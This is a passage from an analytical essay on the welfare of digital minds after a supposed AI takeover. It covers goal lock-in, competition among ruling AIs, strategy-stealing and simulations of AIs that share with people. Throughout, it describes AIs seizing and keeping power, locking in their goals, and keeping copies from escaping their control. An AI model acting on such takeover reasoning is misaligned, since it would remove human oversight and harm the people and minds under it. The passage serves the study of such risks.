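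Tivy's other argument is that a successful value system changes the world until its own concepts no longer fit it. His example is liberty in America, which he thinks was a clear idea in the eighteenth century but has since become ambiguous. This seems to be a serious problem for goals about people, because digital copying might make it unclear what counts as a person. It would matter far less for an AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi. Goals that ignore people might therefore be easier to lock in than humane ones.

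### How bodies control their cells, and how cancer escapes

A body keeps trillions of cells working together for decades, although each cell descends from ancestors that competed with one another. *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms* (Kesebir, 2019) lists several marks of a superorganism, including little heritable variation within the group, a common fate, and ways to resolve conflicts in the group's favour. A human body has all three. Its cells start with almost identical genes because they descend from one fertilised egg. A liver cell has no descendants outside the body, so its genes reach the next generation only through the eggs or sperm. Cells with damaged DNA often stop dividing or destroy themselves, most cells can divide only a limited number of times, and the immune system kills some abnormal cells.

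Cancer begins when a cell acquires mutations that let it escape the body's controls on cell growth. Its descendants multiply, differ from one another and compete for space and nutrients. When a drug kills most of them, the resistant ones can regrow the tumour. This is natural selection within a population of cells that normally prevents it.

Most cancers need several mutations because the body has several safeguards. The chance that all of them fail at once in a single cell is tiny, but the failures can accumulate over many years. A cell that has lost one safeguard may also multiply faster, leaving more cells in which the next safeguard can fail.

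Keeping several copies of its goals protects an AI much better if it repairs each failure before the next one happens. Suppose it keeps three copies, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong per interval. If it never repairs them, there is a 69% chance that at least two have gone wrong after a million intervals. If it repairs them after every interval, the chance that a majority vote among them ever fails in that time is about three in a million. A ruling AI could also keep a master copy of each kind of worker to check the workers against, whereas a body has no master copy of its genes for checking its cells. Starting every worker from a saved file would resemble the way every new body starts from one cell.

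A large population isn't necessarily impossible to control. Elephants have far more cells than people, but they aren't proportionally more likely to die of cancer. They have about 20 copies of *TP53*, a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one. Natural selection could add such safeguards because it acted on a great many animals. A singleton would have only one chance to get its safeguards right, although it could test them on small populations first.

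A ruling AI would need much more reliable control over its populations than a body needs over its cells. A body only has to keep cancer rare until after it reproduces. Most cancers die with the patient, though one that spreads between dogs has outlived the animal in which it arose by thousands of years. A mind that escaped the AI's control could copy itself onto any computer it reached and might eventually replace the AI.

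### What lasting control would do to welfare

A ruling AI that decides how many copies each mind gets can stop competition from favouring minds that suffer. If it also starts every copy from the same saved state, average welfare stays the same, whether it is positive or negative.

A small power with a bad system can't easily keep it forever. Bostrom points out that other states can overtake or invade it, its people can emigrate, and its neighbours' success can inspire reform. None of this can happen to a singleton, because nobody is outside it.

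The same point applies to chance. Suppose a population's welfare in each of 100 periods is independently +5 or −5, with equal probability. Good and bad periods largely cancel out, and the total typically ends within about 50 of zero. If lock-in makes the first period's welfare permanent, the total is either +500 or −500. Lock-in leaves the expected total at zero but makes extreme totals far more likely. If uncontrolled competition would push welfare steadily downward, lock-in also raises the expected total.

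An AI could keep its goals fixed and still change the design of its workers. If it found a more productive design, it would switch to it, and the workers' welfare could rise or fall as a side effect. Once the AI ran out of improvements, or further ones weren't worth searching for, the last design could remain in use for as long as the AI had work to do. If those workers suffered, the AI would have no reason to replace them, and no one else could.

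Much therefore depends on the AI's goals when it locks them in. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might become fixed this century. Even a slight concern for welfare could lead the AI to choose the happier of two worker designs, as in the earlier example. Error correction would preserve that concern as well as any other goal, but it would not restore the concern if the AI had already lost it.

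## What happens if several AIs compete?

After a takeover, several AIs might each control their own computers and digital minds. Selection among these AIs would be blind, with the resources each AI controls in place of offspring and its goals in place of inherited traits. Each AI would still choose which minds to make, copy and delete within its own territory, as a single dominant AI would.

Blind selection among ruling AIs can still change what kind of lives digital minds have. Suppose one AI runs the happier of two worker designs and accepts slightly less output, while its rival runs the more productive but unhappier design. The rival's resources grow faster, so a rising share of all digital minds have the unhappier design, even though neither AI has changed its policy. The rival might eventually become strong enough to seize the first AI's computers and fill them with its own workers.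 Or the first AI might foresee this and switch to the unhappier design at once, like the states in Bostrom's argument.

### How much a small handicap costs

Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, which grow by 10% per period if an AI reinvests everything its workers produce. If one AI instead spends a tenth of that output on better lives for its workers, its resources grow by only 9%. After *t* periods, the faster AI has (1.10/1.09)^*t* times as many resources as the slower one. The last column of the table assumes that both AIs run the same number of minds per unit of resources, and that each of the slower AI's minds has a welfare of +5 and each of the faster AI's has −5.

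| Periods | Faster AI's resources per unit of the slower AI's | Slower AI's share | Average welfare of all the minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 29% | −2.1 |
| 330 | 20 | 5% | −4.5 |
| 1,000 | About 9,000 | 0.01% | −5.0 |

The longer the competition lasts, the more influence the kinder AI loses, until it has almost none. This takes longer if it spends less of its output on better lives. If better lives took only 2% of output, the kinder AI would grow by 9.8% per period instead of 10% and still have 14% of the total after 1,000 periods.

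But steady growth can't last 1,000 periods. The sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much power as people now use. If the two rivals together began with today's power use, they would need the sun's whole output after about 330 periods. Growth beyond that would be slower. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation that expanded in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, while unchecked copying grows exponentially. Once the nearby resources had owners, an AI could increase its share mainly by taking from its rivals or by reaching new stars first.

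Assadi argues that fast technological progress weakens selection on institutions and practices, because new technology may make them disadvantageous before they have spread. If progress stops, the same practices can stay advantageous indefinitely. The long race that ruins the slower AI might therefore begin only when there is little left to invent.

The slower AI in the table never dies out, and after 100 periods it has more than 5,000 times its starting resources. Bostrom distinguishes losing everything to a competitor from holding a shrinking share, but he regards even a shrinking share as a disaster, because the fast growers take space and matter that others would have put to better use. The slower AI's contented minds still count in full toward total welfare, but the faster AI has far more minds, and those may suffer.

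### Which minds would the winners run?

Bostrom described two kinds of population that competition might produce. He was thinking of uploads, or emulated people, competing without a ruler, but an AI that has to match its rivals must also consider which minds produce the most.

In Nick Bostrom's "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario, uploads learn to separate the parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better, so they earn more. An upload stops doing its own arithmetic because it can rent a better arithmetic module, then rents a language module, and finally rents an executive module to review its goals and manage its life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, gradually lose out. The result could be an extremely complex society in which nobody is conscious.

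Bostrom did not claim that this would happen. Modules might work well only when closely fitted together, and the most efficient package might then be about as complex as a human mind. But he saw no strong reason to expect that, since human minds may be the best arrangement only for human brain tissue.

In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are still conscious but do only drab, repetitive, intense work that improves the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Friendship, games, music and sex helped human ancestors reproduce, or came from drives that did, but they may not help a mind that reproduces by copying its file.

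Play and art might survive as displays of fitness, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom doubted this too, because many displays in nature serve sexual selection and uploads needn't reproduce sexually. An auditor could also inspect a mind directly, which would take fewer resources than relying on displays. Some displays also aren't worth having, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed great quantities of their wealth to outdo one another. Minds under a ruling AI would have even less need for display, because the AI could read their records at any time.

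Bostrom presented both scenarios as terrible losses, but neither necessarily involves more suffering than enjoyment. A world of unconscious modules would have zero total welfare, and the drudges might be bored or feel nothing. If wild animals suffer more than they enjoy their lives, as pessimists believe, either world would be an improvement on nature.

Bostrom later raised a worse possibility, that unhappy minds might outproduce happy ones. Hanson expects hard-working emulations to be happy. They disagree about whether, on the same hardware, a mind that likes its work does more of it than a mind that dreads failure. The answer could vary by job, since fear might suit a guard and curiosity might suit a researcher. Nobody has tested this on digital minds. Competition would make the answer matter more, because every AI would have to adopt the best-performing design or fall behind.

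An indifferent singleton that wanted as much output as possible would choose that design too, so competition mainly restricts AIs with other goals. An AI with some concern for its workers can no longer act on it without falling behind its rivals. An AI with a modest goal, such as keeping one building in repair, needs more than a few caretakers if its neighbours want the site, because it must also have guards, factories and the minds to run them. Competition thus favours goals that require large workforces, and it pushes AIs with modest goals to build large workforces too.

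### Races that everyone loses

Some competition leaves every competitor worse off by its own standards. Suppose two AIs each spend 30% of their output on weapons, although they would be equally safe if each spent 5%. Both would prefer that they both had smaller arsenals, but neither will disarm alone. A race to the stars can also leave every side worse off if each burns much of what it finds to travel faster. Coordination can end such races, since every competitor would prefer an agreement that held.

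AIs would make such an agreement for their own benefit, not for the benefit of the minds they ruled. Two AIs indifferent to those minds would free a quarter of their output by ending their arms race. If they used it to run more workers, and the workers had bad lives, total suffering might rise.

The outlook is better if one party cares even slightly about the minds' welfare. In the earlier example, the happier design produced 2% less, and an AI would choose it if it valued a unit of welfare at more than 0.2 units of output. Such an AI could also pay an indifferent rival slightly more than two units of output per hundred to adopt the happier design, and both would gain. But the rival could exploit this concern by threatening to run suffering minds unless it was paid.

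### Contests in which some goals have an edge

Agreements can't end a contest if one competitor wants exactly what the contest produces. The usual example is an AI with "locust-like" goals, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI that wanted paperclips would have a reason not to burn a galaxy for a slight gain in speed, since it could turn the galaxy into paperclips instead. The locust-like AI loses nothing it values by burning the galaxy, so its competitors have nothing to offer it in return for restraint.

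The optimistic reply is that an AI's goals shouldn't affect whether it wins. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. On this view, an AI with better goals can gain resources in the same ways as a ruthless one, then use them differently. An AI that wants happy minds and one that wants paperclips would behave identically until the competition ended. Assadi traces an early version of this argument to Shulman, and describes groups that compete hard until rivals can no longer threaten them, then turn to what they really value.

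Applied to digital minds, this would mean that a caring AI ran unhappy workers during the race and gave its minds good lives afterwards. That might do more good than harm. If the number of workers grows by 10% per period, most of them live near the end of the race, and the total time lived during it is at most 11 periods of life for the final population. If welfare is −5 during the race and +5 afterwards, and the population stays at its final size, the good outweighs the bad after 11 more periods. This assumes that the race ends and that the AI still cares by then.

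The assumption can fail in several ways, and most of them count against the minds an AI rules:

- The winning strategy may itself be what the caring AI objects to. It can copy the strategy only by causing the suffering, while an indifferent rival pays no such price.
- An AI may refuse to lie, steal or break agreements, or it may have vulnerable creatures to protect. A rival without those commitments has more options and fewer targets to defend.
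- An AI that cares a great deal about keeping its goals must check every successor and every distant copy. A rival that is content for any descendant of its own to have power can skip the checks and spread faster. If checking took a tenth of an AI's growth, the effect on its share would be the one in the table above.
- A reckless AI may launch first, while a careful one is still working out what it wants.

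None of these proves that good goals generally lose. Locust-like goals are an extreme case, and nobody knows whether any AI would have them. Caution can also help an AI survive, since a reckless AI may wreck itself or be replaced by successors with other goals. But a caring AI would lose its share if the assumption failed against even one strong rival.

### Does defence beat attack in space?

If an AI could hold its territory with few resources, it could ignore faster-growing neighbours and treat its minds as it liked. Assadi compares this to the Andamanese, foragers on islands in the Indian Ocean, who kept their way of life while farmers displaced foragers across the continents, because farmers could not yet cross the sea. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another.

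People who expect defence to win argue that sending forces across light years takes a lot of resources, while whoever got there first can meet them with a small part of the local resources. Others reply that the most efficient structures in space may be huge and unable to dodge, so defenders would have to build less efficient ones to be safe. An attacker might also find a way to make a star explode, or to trigger the decay of empty space into a different state, which would destroy everything it reached. Physicists don't know whether anyone could do that. It seems too early to be confident that either attack or defence would win.

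Even a perfect defence protects only what an AI already holds, so the physics of travel may matter as much as the physics of war. Suppose that two AIs start from different stars, each keeps whatever it reaches first, and one travels 1% faster because it burns more fuel. The slower AI ends up with a ball of space whose radius is about 50 times the distance between the two stars. If the stars are four light years apart, that radius is about 200 light years, and the faster AI gets the rest of a galaxy some 100,000 light years across. However, if both can travel at almost the speed of light, burning more fuel adds hardly any speed and the advantage shrinks.

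### When could competition end?

Besides a strong defensive advantage, Assadi's conditions for ending competition are a world government and strong coordination among independent powers. If nothing else could end it, the probability that competition determines the future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither).

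With illustrative values of 60%, 50% and 50%, the minimum is 15%. To get it below 1% with three equal factors, someone would have to be more than 78% confident of each condition, even after assuming that the earlier ones had failed. Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, and he recommends no particular figures.

He wrote about humanity, and rival AIs might find it easier to coordinate. Deals between two powers often break down because neither can commit to keeping them. Suppose both agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid fighting, but the second would have to worry that the first will use its new strength to demand more. AIs might solve this by reading one another's code or by jointly building machines that enforce the deal.

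Assadi doubts that this would be easy. An AI built from neural networks may not understand its own code much better than people understand their brains. Joint engineering also gives each side a chance to cheat. In a 2015 contest on nuclear inspections, programmers had to write software that looked honest to expert judges but would approve fake warheads. The winner did this by changing how many bytes the program analysed.

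War could also end the competition. Bostrom supposes that advanced minds could bind themselves permanently to an alliance. In a war, coalitions would compete to recruit uncommitted minds, and some inefficient but worthwhile minds might join the winning side on good terms. The victors would form a kind of singleton, and those terms would be permanent. Digital minds that an AI owned outright could not offer their allegiance in exchange for good terms, so their future would depend on what their ruler negotiated.

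If competition ends, the surviving AIs can choose what to do next. But Assadi points out that competition can change the competitors' values, so their choice may still reflect it. If AIs that cared about welfare were at a disadvantage throughout, few of them might have much power by the time they could choose.

### A model of AIs that police one another

In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether a population of competing AIs could keep spending resources on people when this slows their own growth. The people in his model produce nothing and can't enforce anything. Digital minds would be in a similar position if giving them good lives took resources from their rulers.

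In his simulation, 100 farms, each run by a language model, grow either barley or hops. Each farm follows a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain language. In every round, a barley farm and a hops farm meet, read each other's constitutions and decide whether to trade. If both agree, they brew beer. Each then decides how much to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms close per round. Farms that invested more have better odds of winning the new ones, which inherit the winner's constitution. The agents also revise their constitutions after every round, with a 25% chance that one principle is rewritten from scratch.

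Chassang compared four founding constitutions. "Altruists" send at least half of their beer to people and trade with anyone. "Enforcers" also refuse partners who don't commit to sending at least 40% to people. "Norm enforcers" also refuse anyone who isn't equally choosy about partners. "Pragmatic" norm enforcers apply all these restrictions only while the average farm is sending people more than 40%, and they send less themselves when a partner doesn't share. The figures are totals over 100 rounds, averaged over ten runs.

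| Founding constitution | Beer brewed | Beer sent to people | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Enforcer | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Norm enforcer | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Refusing to trade with selfish farms made sharing last longer, but it wasted a lot of beer. Norm enforcers sent people a larger share of the beer than simple enforcers did, but the amount was hardly larger. Sharing declined in all four cases, falling to about 6% in the last 20 rounds for the first three. The farms' sharing rules became vaguer or conditional, or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best, but the farms rarely became openly selfish.

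#### Why the enforcers lose

A simplified version of the model explains the decline. Let *u* be the share of selfish farms and *s* the share of beer that enforcers send to people. Enforcers trade only with one another, so an enforcer finds a partner with probability 1 − *u* and has (1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) to invest. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms, so it has *u* to invest. Selfish farms grow faster once *u* exceeds (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*). If enforcers give away half their beer, that happens when more than a third of the farms are selfish. A few selfish newcomers die out, but enough can appear by chance to pass the threshold, and getting back below it is much harder.

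With *N* farms and very rare mutations, Chassang shows that the enforcers' long-run share is

(1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) / [1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1)].

When *s* is one half, this is 0.2% for ten farms and practically zero for 100. But good lives for digital workers might take much less than half of an AI's output. If they took 2%, as in the earlier design example, the same formula would give 45% for ten rivals and 12% for 100.

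Pragmatic enforcers do better in theory because they stop giving and stop refusing trade when they are in the minority, so their share of the population doesn't shrink further. If they resume sharing only once they are a large enough majority, then in the long run the population consists entirely of farms that are pragmatic enforcers at least half of the time. Dependants go without help when selfish AIs are common.

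These results hold only if AIs can read one another's principles and need one another's products. Chassang says enforcement can't work if production becomes concentrated. An AI that ruled a whole star system and made everything itself would lose little from a boycott. The model also starts with farms that want to share, and after a misaligned takeover there may be no AIs that want to share and could begin the policing.

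### A model of AIs that need help

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe a reason for AIs to help people even if they don't care about them. The copies of an AI share the same software and infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all. People then decide which copies to restore. If they favour the copies that served them, serving people improves a copy's chance of being restored.

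In each cycle of training and deployment, a shared failure happens with probability *p*. A copy that serves people gives up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used to replicate. After a failure, people restore a helpful copy with probability *a* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *a*, so *a* measures how accurately they direct their help. Let *h* be the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of what people can do for them. If people give no rewards in normal times, the line that grows fastest in the long run has a share of helpful copies equal to

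*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *a* + *h*)/(2*a* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The table uses a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping.

| Accuracy of people's help | AIs' own capacity to recover, relative to people's | Copies that serve people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 21% | 0 |

Even in the best case, four-fifths of the copies serve only themselves. The share of helpful copies falls to zero if people's accuracy drops below about 86%, or if the AIs can recover about a fifth as well without human help as with it.

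Lo and Zhao find several ways this insurance can disappear. If AIs can invest in their own recovery and the investment is productive enough, the fastest-growing line stops serving people altogether. If AIs multiply while people's capacity to help stays fixed, each copy can expect less help, and serving people becomes less worthwhile. People who work to tell helpful AIs from selfish ones take on a burden that others avoid, so that habit can die out too. And if people enforce good behaviour by controlling which AIs they deploy, the behaviour may fade once the control ends.

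After a takeover, digital minds would have much less bargaining power than the people in this model. An AI might depend heavily on its workers to run its factories and repair its computers, but it could choose their design, and it would have little reason to build workers that could refuse to restore a cruel ruler. Rivalry between employers has sometimes helped human workers because they could leave for a better job. A digital worker can't leave unless its ruler lets it, and a rival AI that wanted its skills could steal a copy of it without offering it anything.
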